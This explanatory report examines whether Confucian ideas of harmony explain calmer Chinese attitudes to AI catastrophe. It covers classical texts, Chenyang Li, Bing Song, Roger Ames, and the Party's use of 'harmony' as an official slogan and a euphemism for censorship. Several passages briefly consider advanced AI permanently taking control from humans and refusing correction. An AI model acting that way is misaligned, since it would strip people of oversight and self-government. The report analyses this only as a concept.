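# Confucian harmony ethics as an explanation of Chinese views on AI catastrophe

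## The claim and the Confucian idea of harmony

Confucianism is a tradition of ethical and political thought that grew out of the teachings of Confucius, who lived in eastern China from 551 to 479 BCE. Its classic books deal mostly with how to live with other people, such as parents, rulers, friends and neighbours. Harmony (he 和, in modern Chinese usually hexie 和谐) is one of its recurring ideals, and some writers on artificial intelligence now use it to explain why Chinese people supposedly fear an AI catastrophe less than Westerners do. They argue that Confucian thought prizes harmony and defines beings by their relations to one another, so Chinese people see a very intelligent machine as a partner to get along with, while Westerners see a rival. This report calls their argument the harmony explanation.

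The argument bundles three claims:

1. Chinese people fear AI catastrophe less than Westerners do.
2. Confucian thought presents AI as a partner to humans and not as a rival.
3. Chinese people fear AI catastrophe less because they have absorbed this Confucian picture.

Chinese people could be calm about AI even if the Confucian classics offered no comfort about machines, and they could be terrified even if the classics did. Even if the public is calm and the classics are comforting, the two may be unconnected. People might be calm because new technology has made most of them richer within living memory, or they might only sound calm because it is risky to publish alarming views.

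The claims also need different kinds of evidence. Surveys or interviews can show what people fear, but working out what Confucian thought implies about AI requires reading the texts. A philosopher who argues that Confucians *ought* to welcome AI has not shown that anybody does. The causal claim is the hardest to support. Good evidence for it would be, for example, that Chinese people with strongly Confucian values fear catastrophe less than their less Confucian neighbours, or that South Koreans, who share much of the heritage but live under a very different government, are as calm about AI as Chinese people are.

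"AI catastrophe" here means advanced AI causing human extinction or permanently taking control from humans. It excludes harms such as job loss, excessive data collection and voice-cloning fraud, which people can fear without ever having considered whether humanity will survive. International surveys tend to find Chinese respondents more optimistic about AI than Western ones, but someone who agrees that AI products do more good than harm may well be thinking of translation apps, and has not given an opinion on extinction.

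### Harmony in the classical texts

The early Chinese writers who discussed *he* (和, "harmony") contrasted it with *tong* (同), which means sameness or going along. Most of them stressed that *he* can include disagreement, whereas "harmony" in everyday English suggests that nobody is arguing.

One of the earliest discussions of harmony comes from the Guoyu, or Discourses of the States, a collection of speeches. The translator Eric Henry, in *Tales From Zhèng and Chǔ*, dates the passage to the fourth century BCE, though it is set some four hundred years earlier, near the end of the Western Zhou dynasty. A nobleman asks the court archivist, Bo, whether the dynasty will fall. Bo is sure it will, because the king has dismissed the counsellors who had any insight and kept those who follow him blindly. Bo says that blind compliance produces nothing that lasts but that harmony is fruitful, and he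 defines harmony as using one thing to correct a different thing. He points out that a single note does not please the ear, and that the old kings combined earth with metal, wood, water and fire, blended the five flavours, took wives from other clans and chose officials who knew different things.

Bo's line contrasting harmony and sameness (和实生物，同则不继) is still in use. *和而不同*, a short bilingual explainer in the Communist Youth League's newspaper, China Youth Daily, translates it as harmony begetting new things while uniformity leads to no continuation.

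In this speech, Bo predicts that the dynasty will last less than three harvests and urges the nobleman to find a refuge at once. In 771 BCE raiders did kill the Zhou king, and the court moved east. Whoever wrote the speech down already knew this, so Bo deserves little credit as a forecaster. Still, this early account of harmony is part of an argument that catastrophe is close and that the ruler cannot see it because nobody around him disagrees with him. That counts against the expectation that the idea of harmony makes people calm.

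Modern readers sometimes read more into the passage than it contains. In *以他平他谓之和*, the philosopher Zhang uses Bo's definition as the basis for an ethic of dialogue between cultures, in which each side treats the other as an equal and neither tries to destroy the other. This may be an excellent way to conduct a dialogue, but it is Zhang's recommendation for the present. Bo was talking about a king and his ministers, who were not equals.

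The best-known comparison is in the Zuozhuan, an ancient Chinese chronicle. The history blog Frog in Well's *Like mixing water with water* (2009) reprints the passage in Yuri Pines's translation. The duke of Qi remarks that only one courtier, Liangqiu Ju, is in harmony with him, and the statesman Yan Ying replies that Ju merely conforms. Yan Ying compares harmony to a stew. The cook adds water, salt and plum vinegar to fish or meat, making up for whatever is lacking and toning down whatever is too strong. In government, a good minister likewise points out any fault in a plan the duke likes, so that the plan gets better, and speaks up for whatever is right in a plan the duke rejects. Ju always agrees with the duke, which Yan Ying compares to seasoning water with more water that no one would want to drink.

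The Analects, the collection of sayings that later followers attributed to Confucius, states the idea in one sentence. The morally cultivated person (the junzi) harmonizes with others without trying to be the same as them, and the small person does the reverse (13.23). Other passages develop the idea. In Eno's translation, *The Analects of Confucius* (2015), a duke asks whether a single saying could ruin a state, and Confucius suggests a ruler's boast that the best thing about ruling is that no one contradicts him (13.15). When a disciple asks how to serve a ruler, Confucius answers, "Do not deceive him, but be willing to offend him" (14.22). Eno cautions that followers assembled the book over two or three centuries and that little of it reliably records Confucius's own words. The harmony explanation depends on what the tradition taught, so the uncertainty about who said it first hardly matters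 here.

So correction is part of harmony from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Ethics* points out that the major early Confucians told subordinates to speak up when a ruler went wrong, but none of them argued for protecting a frank subordinate from an angry ruler. The Analects also gives advice for when the state has lost its way: act as though in danger and "make your speech compliant" (14.3). A tradition with both kinds of advice can produce outspoken critics and also people who keep their worries to themselves, and outsiders can easily mistake the second group for people who have no worries.

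### Chenyang Li's reconstruction

The philosopher Chenyang Li has done much to turn these scattered remarks into a theory. Li (2008), in *The Philosophy of Harmony in Classical Confucianism*, treats harmony as both a description of how the world works and a standard for how people should act, and denies that it means "perfect agreement". Harmony can exist within a person, a family, or a state, between states, and between humans and nature. At every level it comes from different things acting on each other under some tension, and takes continual effort.

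Li (2020), in *Active Harmony, Passive Harmony, Freedom, and Domination*, lists five features of harmony: difference, tension, cooperation, mutual transformation and renewal. Li's example is a married couple. Suppose one saves and the other spends. This difference causes friction, which pushes each to make allowances. In time, the saver may learn to enjoy a holiday and the spender to set money aside for repairs. When a new disagreement arises, they have to adjust again. Li also requires equity, meaning that each party gets its due over the long run, though not necessarily an equal share.

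Li distinguishes harmony most sharply from domination, in which one party controls another by force or by the threat of unpleasant consequences. He makes the absence of domination a precondition of active harmony. People confuse domination with harmony because domination can be peaceful. On Li's reading, Ju agreed with the duke out of fear, so the pleasant relationship the duke boasted about was soft domination. Hierarchy doesn't rule out harmony, since a duke and a minister could be in harmony if the minister were free to object and the duke listened.

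Li's distinction bears directly on the harmony explanation, although the chapter is not about AI. If AI systems ran everything, kept people fed and safe, and answered to no human being, there might be no violence and very little complaint. By Li's standard this would probably be domination, because one side would hold all the power and the other would go along with it. A person who had absorbed harmony in this sense would have a reason to fear a permanent loss of control. Harmony would explain calm about AI only if people also believed that AI will accept correction and give others their due, and that belief is not part of the ideal of harmony.

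There is also some doubt about how central harmony is to Confucianism. Li's abstract for *The Confucian Ideal of Harmony* (2006) calls it probably the most cherished ideal in Chinese culture but arguably the most understudied. Li also concedes that neither the Analects nor the Mencius says much about it. A reviewer of Li's book on the subject, quoted in *New Book by Chenyang Li* on the philosophy blog Warp, Weft, and Way, observed that three thousand years of Confucianism had produced no earlier book-length study of harmony. The reviewer meant this as praise, and noted that liberals also took a long time to write properly about liberty. Yat-hung Leung's *Harmony as a Manifestation of the Central Confucian Concept of Benevolence* argues against Li that the supreme value is benevolence, not harmony.

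An ideal can shape a culture without anyone writing a treatise on it. Li quotes a popular proverb that when the family is in harmony, everything thrives, and proverbs surely reach more people than the Guoyu does. But proverbs may spread the ordinary sense of the word, in which nobody quarrels, and the modern government's use of "harmony" for social order also encourages that sense. If the public holds this simpler idea of harmony, defenders of the harmony explanation cannot cite Yan Ying's stew analogy as authority for it.

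### Persons, ritual and graded love

The other half of the harmony explanation is *relational personhood*, the view that relations and roles make someone a person, rather than an inner essence such as reason. On this view, a woman who is a daughter, a teacher and an older sister has no deeper self that would remain without these relations. When her mother dies, she loses part of who she is as well as someone she loved.

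The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a milder version, in which being someone's child *can be* part of a person's identity and people become most fully persons in relationships of care and respect. It also rejects the common idea that Confucians simply rank the group above the individual. In its example, the family's good includes the individual's own. Shun, a legendary king famous for devotion to his parents, married without telling them. He knew that his father would refuse permission and that the refusal would make Shun bitter towards his parents, so he kept quiet to save the relationship.

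If relations make a person, then a machine that has taught a child every day for ten years might have some claim to be one, but this doesn't follow if relations only complete a being who was already human. The milder view has classical support. Mencius, the most influential Confucian after the founder, held that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion, and that a being without this compassion was not human. This compassion looks a lot like an inner essence, though one made of feeling instead of reason.

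*Ren* 仁, usually translated as humaneness or benevolence, is the central Confucian virtue. In the *Analects* it sometimes means complete goodness and sometimes the narrower virtue of caring about others, and Confucius's disciples repeatedly try to define it, without success. A person shows *ren* in the narrower sense when they turn their music down, without being asked, because the baby upstairs has just fallen asleep.

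*Li* 禮 (unrelated to the philosopher's surname) is ritual propriety. It covers sacrifices and funerals, but also table manners and how to greet a guest. A short passage in the Analects illustrates this well. When a blind music master visits, Confucius tells him when he has reached the steps and then his mat, and who is sitting where (15.42). A disciple asks whether that is the proper way to speak to a music master, and Confucius says that it is. The form and the concern for the guest are hard to separate here, and Confucians did not want them separated. Confucius asks elsewhere what a man who is not *ren* has to do with ritual (3.3).

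*Graded love* is the teaching that people owe most to family, less to other people and least to things. Mencius describes it as affection for kin, humaneness towards people and sparing care for things. Someone with one free evening would spend it with their sick mother rather than help a neighbour move house, and would look after a good bicycle but not grieve for it. In one stark case, a lord praises a man who testified against his own father for stealing a sheep, and Confucius answers that where he comes from, upright fathers and sons cover up for each other (13.18). Eno notes that other early Chinese texts side with the son who testified. Graded love is an odd basis for arguing that AI should be a partner, because a machine would seem to start at the bottom, among the things.

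The *triad* is the idea that heaven, earth and humanity are three powers that together keep the world going. According to the Zhongyong, a short classic on balance and harmony, people who fully realize their own nature and the nature of other things can help heaven and earth transform and nourish the world, and so form a triad with them. Rice farming is a fair small-scale example, since heaven sends the rain and the seasons, earth provides the soil, and the farmer builds the terraces and plants on time.

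The triad supports at best a modest form of non-anthropocentrism, the view that humans do not rank above the rest of nature, though writers often cite it as evidence for that view. Humans are not entitled to treat the world as their property, but they have a role in it that nothing else can fill. Li gives these writers some support, holding that in the Confucian view the world does not exist for just one kind of thing and that monopoly and hegemony go against the spirit of harmony. But humanity is one of only three members of the triad, which leaves out tigers, rivers and tools, and Xunzi, the third great early Confucian, called humans the most precious things under heaven. A machine that took over the human role would be hard to describe as a fourth partner.

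### Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist ideas

Writers on AI often run Confucianism together with Daoism and Buddhism as "Eastern" or "Chinese" thought. The three have certainly mixed. The Neo-Confucians who revived the tradition from about the eleventh century borrowed from both of the others. Nor did Confucians own the word he. Cheng (2020), in *试论春秋战国时期的和同思想*, an essay on harmony and sameness in pre-imperial thought, finds Confucians, Daoists and Mohists all discussing the pair, while the Legalists, who trusted in rewards and punishments, hardly touched it. (Cheng's abstract goes on to commend these ideas for promoting socialist core values, so it is partly a recommendation as well as a history.)

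But the schools had different ideals. The Daoist ideal in the Daodejing is a pair of small states so close together that people in each can hear the other's roosters and dogs, yet never visit. Li calls this passive harmony. The two states live in peace and don't interfere with each other, but they don't work together either. Daoists thought that Confucians tried much too hard to create harmony. They did not obviously favor technology either. In the Zhuangzi, the other great Daoist classic, a gardener who carries water by the jar hears about a machine that could irrigate a hundred plots in a day. He laughs and turns it down, saying that people who use ingenious contraptions end up with scheming minds.

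Buddhism, which reached China from India around the first century CE, starts from suffering and how to end it. Buddhists deny that anyone has a fixed self, and they extend compassion to every being that can suffer, with no special priority for one's parents. A Buddhist would first ask whether an AI can suffer, while a Confucian would ask what role it plays and what it owes to whom, and a Daoist might ask why anyone needed to build it. An author who combines Buddhist selflessness, Daoist non-interference and Confucian social roles can arrive at a very welcoming attitude to AI, but it would be a mistake to credit that attitude to Confucian harmony.

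## The case that harmony makes AI look like a partner

Bing Song has probably done more than anyone to state the harmony explanation in a form that critics can examine. Song directs the China Center of the Berggruen Institute, an international research institute. Starting in late 2017, the center held a series of workshops for Chinese AI scientists and philosophers, which led to a book in Chinese in March 2020. *Intelligence and Wisdom*, the institute's press release for the book, lists seventeen contributors. That August, Song summarised the discussions for foreign readers in the magazine Noema, and a shorter English edition of the book followed in 2021.

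In the Noema essay *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, Song reports that many Chinese philosophers worry, much as Westerners do, that data manipulation is wearing away free will and that people will lose their sense of purpose. But she says the prospect of an AI catastrophe, which she calls existential risk, has caused much less panic in China than in the West. She cites no survey for this difference and treats it as obvious. She then proposes three habits of thought that help explain it.

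### Song's three habits of thought

The most important habit is non-anthropocentrism. Song argues that Confucians, Daoists and Buddhists never put humans at the top of nature. The triad places humanity between heaven and earth, in an order it has to adapt to, and Buddhists hold that all sentient beings are equal. People whose self-respect depends on ranking above the rest of nature because they alone can reason would naturally dread a machine that reasoned better, but people raised on Confucian, Daoist or Buddhist ideas have no such rank to lose. Song also argues that humans have always lived alongside beings that outdo them in some way, and Daoist teaching is full of immortals, so a digital super-being would just be one more. Song notes that some Confucian and Daoist scholars have begun to think of AIs as possible companions or friends.

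Modesty about one's rank is a decent answer to wounded pride, but it doesn't protect anyone from dying or losing control, which is what people who fear AI catastrophe are afraid of. A shepherd can believe that wolves have as much right to the valley as he does and still bring the sheep in at night. The example of the immortals doesn't help much either, because people who believe in powerful spirits tend to make them offerings, which suggests they don't feel relaxed about them.

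In Song (2021), the English edition of the book, Song claims only that living with more capable beings "will not inevitably lead to a dystopia". Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in five could agree with that. In the Noema essay, she also argues for restraint from the same premise. She says AI is not a natural development, so people who respect nature should guide it and sometimes suppress it.

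The second habit, acceptance of change, comes mainly from the Book of Changes (the Yijing, or I Ching), an ancient divination manual that Confucians and Daoists both treat as a classic. Its readers learn that everything is always changing, and that a wise person foresees change and adapts. Song quotes Richard Wilhelm, a German missionary who translated the book: "There is no situation without a way out." Mencius also praised Confucius for suiting his conduct to the time, and Buddhists teach that nothing lasts. People who think like this will see intelligent machines as one more change, and they won't panic.

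This is good advice for most of what AI might do to people. A translator who loses work to software can learn another trade. But extinction and a permanent loss of control are situations without a way out. Nobody can adapt to them afterwards, so a careful reader of the Book of Changes might well conclude that people should worry about them beforehand.

The third habit is self-cultivation. All three schools teach that a good society starts with people improving themselves. Song reports that many Chinese philosophers therefore want people to respond to existential risk by looking inward, since humans "may be the crux of the problem" and won't build morally sound AI unless they are morally serious themselves. This view places the danger in AI's makers rather than in the machine, so whether it reduces people's fear depends on what they think of the makers. Song's list of modern faults (zero-sum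 competition, maximizing wealth, unbridled individualism) gives little reassurance about them, so self-cultivation looks much more like a recommendation than a reason people are calm about AI.

### Ames and the single world

Song's three habits are as much Daoist and Buddhist as Confucian. Roger Ames, a translator of the Analects who teaches at Peking University, makes a more purely Confucian argument. The Berggruen Institute's *Confucian Commonsense Meets the AI Revolution* (2020) summarises a talk in which Ames argued that Westerners inherited a picture of two worlds. In this picture, God fixes the order of things from outside and only God may create, so people who make new kinds of being are trespassing, as Frankenstein did. The word "robot" comes from a Czech play of 1920 and derives from a word for forced labour. Westerners thus imagined the intelligent machine as a slave from the start,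 and slave owners have good reason to fear a revolt.

On Ames's account, Confucians inherited a view of the world as a single whole with nothing outside it, so human culture and tools belong to nature as much as birdsong does. In the Book of Changes, one sage knots the first nets, another makes farm tools and opens a market, and later sages harness oxen and invent bows and writing. These were all new technologies once, and people absorbed them for the benefit of the world. Song, commenting on the talk, applied the idea to AI, arguing that people who fear conquest by machines insist on dominating them, and that neither side needs to fear conquest if humans and machines share one moral order and neither ranks above the other.

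This is the strongest form of the harmony explanation. It accounts for Western fear as well as Chinese calm, because people who never thought of AI as a slave have no reason to expect a slave revolt. But an AI could be dangerous without resenting anyone, just as engineers who flood a valley to build a dam have no grudge against the voles. The explanation also depends on AI sharing a moral order with people, which is in doubt. Ames seems to see this. He says that atomic bombs are not consistent with a flourishing cosmos, and his comfort about robots depends on designers making certain that they fit human values as they move from factories into health care and family life.

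The claim that nobody ranks above anybody is also odd coming from a Confucian. In *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, a survey of Chinese thinking on AI ethics, Di Toro (2026) points out that the five basic Confucian relationships are all hierarchical, with duties on both sides. She includes friendship, which for Confucians involves moral hierarchy. A Confucian could perhaps give AI a junior role with duties attached, but then somebody would have to make sure that AI stayed in that role.

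### Robots as companions and as tools

The journalist Tom Cassauwers brought the argument to a general audience in *How Confucianism could put fear about Artificial Intelligence to bed*, published in the online magazine OZY in 2019. He suggests that individualism, warlike uses of technology, Christian expectations of the apocalypse and a sharp division between body and soul might explain why Westerners are obsessed with both technological doom and technological paradise. If so, Western fear may be what needs a cultural explanation, and Chinese people may be calmer just because they did not grow up with Christian ideas of the apocalypse.

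Cassauwers then turns to relational personhood. The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong tells him that for Confucians personhood "is not a given" and takes work, so people can attribute it to a robot that performs ethically relevant human roles and duties. This gives a Confucian grounds for welcoming a good robot without implying that robots will be good. A machine that seized power would be failing in its role about as badly as possible. In a podcast episode later that year, Philosophical Disquisitions' *Wong on Confucianism, Robots and Moral Deskilling* (2019), Wong also discussed how robots disrupt morality and affect people's capacity to develop virtues. Cassauwers's other main example is the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori's Buddhist argument, made in the 1970s, that a robot could in principle reach enlightenment.

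In *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, Fung and Etienne (2021) compare the eight AI principles that a Chinese government committee issued in 2019 with the European Union's requirements for trustworthy AI, and trace the differences to Confucianism and the Enlightenment. The European requirements mostly set limits to protect individuals, while the Chinese principles mostly describe a goal for society to move towards. For example, AI in Europe "must be fair", whereas developers in China should remove prejudice as far as they can. Fung and Etienne see a similar difference in how people imagine robots, as assistants and companions in China and as rebels in the West. They add that Chinese people have had little interest in pondering existential risk since the early 1990s.

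That date is hard to explain by Confucianism, which is many centuries older. It fits much better with the decades of economic growth that Fung and Etienne describe in the same passage. Besides Confucianism, they credit high trust in the government, friendly media coverage and different science fiction. Mainland China was mostly closed to the outside world before the 1980s, so few people there grew up with *1984* or the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Fung, who became a roboticist, recalls a children's story from the 1970s about service robots and computer shopping. China even has a surveillance system named Skynet, which is also the name of the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films.

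Any of these causes might account for much of the calm, and Fung and Etienne don't try to measure them separately. Japan is a rough test because it has a similar Confucian and Buddhist heritage, but the Japanese trust their government less and have produced plenty of apocalyptic science fiction. They are still fairly optimistic about AI. A defender of the harmony explanation could cite this as support, since the two countries share that heritage. Fung and Etienne instead attribute Japanese optimism to the long use of robots in the country's factories and health care.

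Danit Gal, a researcher on AI ethics, adds South Korea to the comparison. Gal (2019), in *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics*, places the three countries on a scale from AI as a tool to AI as a partner. China comes out divided. Its policy documents lean towards the tool end, while local practice and culture experiment with partnership. Heath (2020), summarising Gal's chapter, gives some examples:

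- The AI scientist Yi Zeng leads a set of principles for harmony between humans and AI, which include the ideas that an AI should have privacy and that people should not be biased against machines.
- Hanniman Huang proposes treating AI as a new species that could eventually join human society.
- XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot modelled on a teenage girl, has more than 660 million users, and many of them treat it as a friend or love interest.
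- Xian'er, a robot monk, has more than a million followers.

So the idea of AI as a partner is not just a philosophers' invention, but the robot monk is Buddhist, and Gal finds Huang's proposal in line with the Chinese Buddhist idea that everything can be cultivated towards enlightenment. The comparison with Japan and South Korea fits a Confucian explanation even less well. Japan is at the partner end of the scale, and Gal traces some of its customs, such as funeral rites for broken robot dogs, to Shinto and Buddhist beliefs about spirits in objects. South Korea, with its deep Confucian heritage, has the clearest ranking of humans over machines. Under one Korean code of ethics, an AI that serves several people should follow whoever has the highest priority or the closest relationship. This is much like graded love, but applied to whom the machine should obey. Three countries are too few to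 prove much, but if Confucianism led people to see AI as a partner, South Korea should not be the country that most firmly insists AI is a tool.

Some recent versions put less weight on partnership. Jan Krikke, writing in Asia Times in late 2025, repeats that the Chinese tradition sees intelligence as continuous with nature and not as humanity's rival. But Krikke also describes AI in China as mainly a tool, and attributes calm about AI to confidence that the institutions that steered industrialization can manage it too. This is a different explanation, because people can trust their institutions without holding any view about harmony, and a bad enough accident could destroy that trust without changing their view of harmony.

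Old North Whale Review's July 2026 essay *Why the West Fears AI and China Doesn't* begins by asking why AI never sets off a fear deeper than unemployment among Chinese people. The writer accepts that memories of the mass layoffs of the 1990s taught them to adapt instead of resisting. The question is still a fair challenge to purely economic accounts, because living through layoffs might make people calmer about losing a job, but it is less clear why it would make them calmer about everyone dying.

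### Doubting superintelligence and being comfortable with it

Song also briefly mentions a reason for the lack of panic that has nothing to do with harmony. Many Chinese philosophers, she writes, are "simply not convinced" that machines will become more intelligent than humans. The harmony explanation applies only to people who expect superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and think humans could live happily beside it. Song doesn't estimate how many of the calm philosophers hold each view, and a survey that asked only whether they were worried would not separate the two groups.

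The difference matters because people who doubt that machines will overtake humans should become more worried as machines improve, whereas people who are comfortable with superintelligence have no reason to. That doubt has become harder to maintain. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that AI models usually match or beat the skilled humans it tested on coding and optimization tasks. If Chinese philosophers now become more frightened, their earlier calm probably came from doubt. If they stay calm while accepting that machines will overtake people, the harmony explanation gains some support.

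Song still had this doubt in May 2025. In *Ideas for a Changing World*, a lecture at the University of Tokyo, Song (2025) quotes warnings about AI from the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but describes machine intelligence as limited to particular domains, poor at transferring what it learns, and without emotions. She also contrasts intelligence with wisdom, which includes knowing one's limits. Progress in AI may never refute this contrast, since a very capable machine could still be unwise, but such a machine is roughly what people who fear AI catastrophe are afraid of.

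### What is left for Confucianism

Song also concedes that Confucians seem "the most alarmed" of all the philosophers, which weakens a specifically Confucian explanation more than her other concessions do. They worry about robots in family relationships and elder care because Confucian ethics rests on bloodlines and family roles. Di Toro describes similar worries in the work of Gan Chunsong, a contributor to Song's book. Gan holds that children become full members of society through the joys and frustrations of studying with a teacher, and that this is lost when an AI takes over the process.

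The harmony explanation presents AI as a comforting partner, but these Confucians are alarmed about elder care because the machine may become a partner. Their alarm is not about extinction. In their view, a robot that lifts an old man out of bed is a useful appliance, but one that becomes his closest companion has taken over what his daughter owes him. Ames starts from the same duty to parents but concludes that companion robots could make the last years of life happier. The tradition evidently leaves room for both views, so a Confucian's feelings about AI must also depend on something else.

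Much of the reassurance in these accounts came from Daoism and Buddhism, not Confucianism. The immortals are Daoist, while the equality of all sentient beings and the enlightened robots are Buddhist. An excerpt from *Machine Decision Is Not Final* in Big Think (2025) identifies Buddhism as perhaps the largest source of any pro-machine tendency in Chinese thought. It also notes that early practitioners of the schools Song cites often criticized machines. The book's introduction, *Fleeting Forces and Clever Machinations* (Urbanomic), traces worries about destruction beyond human control as far back as the Warring States period (475–221 BCE), when writers imagined self-driving carriages and mechanical spy birds.

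The best remaining Confucian material is a line by the eleventh-century Neo-Confucian Zhang Zai, who wrote that all people are his brothers and sisters and "all things are my companions". Song's Tokyo lecture relies heavily on it. The word for things, *wu* 物, covers stones, animals and objects that people make. Song counts AI systems as *wu* that can learn and make decisions, and therefore as companions. She credits the scholar Yao Zhongqiu with first applying the line to AI. This is a real Confucian text and a fairly natural reading of it. But Zhang Zai was describing how a good person regards things, and Song's own example is a rule against wantonly wasting or destroying them. The line gives no reason to expect that things will be equally considerate in return. Zhang Zai also distinguished people from things by calling only people his siblings.

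A good reply to all this is that culture reaches people who never read any philosophy, as the proverb about family harmony does. It may therefore not matter what philosophers think, including the alarmed Confucian professors, or which school an idea came from. Ames speaks of Confucian "commonsense", which each generation takes over, adapts and hands on. Noema's *The East Has A Philosophy For The Future*, a companion piece to Song's essay, refers to the "residual echoes" of old pictures of the cosmos. Park (2023), in *Love Thy AI?*, suggests that popular media amplify the Christian and Confucian worldviews and can then influence how people in different places receive AI. Ordinary people may have picked up a vague sense that the world is one connected whole and that newcomers can find a place in it, without the qualifications about blood ties.

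This could well be true, and it is the form of the harmony explanation most worth testing. But the ideas that spread this way mix Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist thought with a good deal of modern material, so it is hard to say why the result should be called Confucian. Confucian values also met opposition as they were passed down. Fung and Etienne recall that reformers in the May Fourth Movement of 1919 repudiated them and wanted "Mr. Science" and "Mr. Democracy" in place of "Mr. Confucius". Song herself writes that the human-centred outlook is still prevalent in rapidly industrializing China. If so, many of the people whose calm she wants to explain do not hold the belief she thinks is responsible for it.

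## The case that harmony is official language

Two Chinese lists of AI principles published in 2019 mention harmony. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence issued the Beijing AI Principles in May, and an expert committee set up by the government issued the National Governance Principles in June. The Communist Party had been using "harmony" as a slogan for fifteen years by then, so the word may not reflect ancient ideas like Yan Ying's stew. On the rival account, it is *official framing*, meaning wording that serves a government's purposes, whether or not the authors or the public believe it. If so, the documents are poor evidence of what Chinese people fear.

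### From a slogan to AI policy

Hu Jintao, who led the Party from 2002 to 2012, made "harmonious society" (hexie shehui 和谐社会) a theme of his rule. China Media Project's *Harmonious Society*, an entry in a dictionary of Party phrases, dates its formal introduction to a Central Committee meeting in September 2004. Two decades of market reform had made the country much richer but had also produced huge income gaps, rural anger and a lot of pollution, and Party leaders worried about their legitimacy. They wanted all groups and classes to work together. In the Party's decision, the sentence that introduced the phrase ends with "maintaining social stability".

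The campaign grew in October 2006, when a four-day Central Committee meeting passed a long resolution on building a harmonious society (Miller 2007, *Hu Jintao and the Sixth Plenum*). The official summary of the meeting calls Chinese society harmonious in general but admits to many "contradictions and problems" (reprinted in CECC, *Communique of the Sixth Plenum of the 16th CPC Central Committee*). The CECC, a US government commission that monitors China, took the meeting as a sign that the Party was worried about growing unrest.

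*Can Development Dissolve Spears and Shields?* (Herschler Mattern, 2007) treats the resolution as Hu's own contribution to Marxist ideology. Its title plays on the Chinese word for "contradiction", literally "spear-shield", which was one of Mao Zedong's favourite terms. The slogan therefore drew at least as much on Marxism as on the Analects.

According to an essay published by the Hoover Institution, an American research institute, the largest database of Chinese journals lists about 30 articles from 2003 with "harmony" in their titles, about 150 from 2004 and 6,600 from 2005. That increase is too fast to reflect a change in what Chinese scholars believed. State media had to use the word, and academics who hoped to influence officials found it an easy way to look acceptable. The frequency of "harmony" in recent Chinese writing is therefore weak evidence of Confucian belief.

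From 2012 the Party promoted a list of twelve "core socialist values". The Center for Strategic Translation's *Core Socialist Values* explains that harmony is one of the four values for the nation, alongside prosperity, democracy and civilized behaviour. It adds that Party leaders hoped the list would fill a moral vacuum and protect citizens from liberal ideas. The list appears on classroom walls and highway billboards.

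The list also became a content rule for AI developers. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes security requirements for generative AI that a Chinese standards committee issued that year. The main risks in the requirements include content that violates core socialist values, for example by inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the nation's image or damaging social stability. A chatbot could produce such content without being capable of threatening humanity.

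### How "harmonized" came to mean censored

China Digital Times' *River crab* explains that Hu's government justified censorship as necessary for a harmonious society, so people online began to say that a deleted post had "been harmonized" (bei hexie 被和谐). They also wrote "river crab" (hexie 河蟹), which sounds almost the same, and "crab" was already slang for a bully. One popular picture shows a crab wearing three watches, a pun on the "Three Represents", the slogan of Hu's predecessor Jiang Zemin. *Harmony as language policy in China* (Wang 2016) describes songs and myths about the river crab and its companion the "grass mud horse", whose name sounds like an obscenity.

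The joke is that a society becomes harmonious once nobody can hear the people who disagree. Yan Ying would have called this sameness. The classics do contain a passage that gives the censors some support, though modern officials seldom quote it. According to the Hoover Institution essay, one ancient chronicle has Confucius say that a government achieves harmony by balancing leniency with harshness, so that each corrects the other's excesses.

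Nordin and Richaud (2014), in *Subverting official language and discourse in China?*, interviewed Chinese university students between 2009 and 2011 and argued that this slang is not simply resistance, since it can also depoliticize a subject. A student who jokes about a "harmonized" (censored) post may only want to make a friend laugh. Still, the slang shows that many young, educated people knew "harmony" as a government word and heard it with some irony. Someone who remembers the joke may not be reassured by a promise of harmony between humans and machines, because the promise doesn't specify who would impose that harmony on whom.

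### The Party's changing view of Confucius

The harmony explanation assumes that Confucian ideas reached the present without too much interruption. But the Party, which traces its roots to the anti-Confucian May Fourth Movement, tried to interrupt them for much of the twentieth century. According to the Hoover Institution essay, Mao openly despised classical values, and the historical figures he praised were mostly rebels against the Confucian mainstream. The Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976 was his last and probably most destructive attempt to get rid of the old culture. Someone who started primary school in 1966 is now in their late sixties, so the people who lived through it are the parents and grandparents of today's internet users.

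Scholars began reviving Confucianism in the 1980s, and the Party joined in after the army crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square in June 1989. That October, the government celebrated the 2,540th anniversary of Confucius's birth. Gu Mu, a senior Party figure, told the guests that science and technology held limitless promise but also created new problems for humanity, so people needed more culture to achieve harmony with each other and with nature. If "AI" replaced "science and technology", his remarks could open a Chinese AI policy document from thirty years later.

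Some of the revival came from abroad. Two professors in the United States, Yü Ying-shih at Princeton and Tu Wei-ming at Harvard, deeply influenced Chinese thinkers by defending traditional values. In late 2001 the Party leader Li Ruihuan returned from a study trip to Singapore, and the People's Daily repeatedly quoted him on the harmony he had found there within families and among ethnic groups. Singapore was rich, orderly and not very democratic, which made it an attractive model.

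Hu used the classics loosely. In a speech in February 2005, he quoted Confucius as saying that harmony is prized above all. The line actually comes from a disciple, who went on to say that harmony alone is not enough and that ritual has to regulate it. Hu next cited Mozi, a harsh critic of the Confucians. According to the Hoover essay, he was presenting sages of every school as agreeing that everyone should get along.

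All this counts against Ames's idea of a Confucian common sense passed down the generations, but less against the claim that ordinary families kept some Confucian habits. Even during a campaign against Confucius, a grandmother could tell the children not to quarrel at dinner. But that teaches them respect for family peace, which is many steps away from a view about superintelligence.

### Hine and Floridi on the AI principles

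In *Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics*, Hine and Floridi (2022) apply this kind of argument to AI policy in detail. They discuss three sets of AI ethics principles approved by Chinese government institutions and find the word hexie in two. The Beijing AI Principles pair harmony with cooperation, and the National Governance Principles pair it with friendliness. Both sets appear concerned with the flourishing of all humanity, but Hine and Floridi call them "inherently contradictory".

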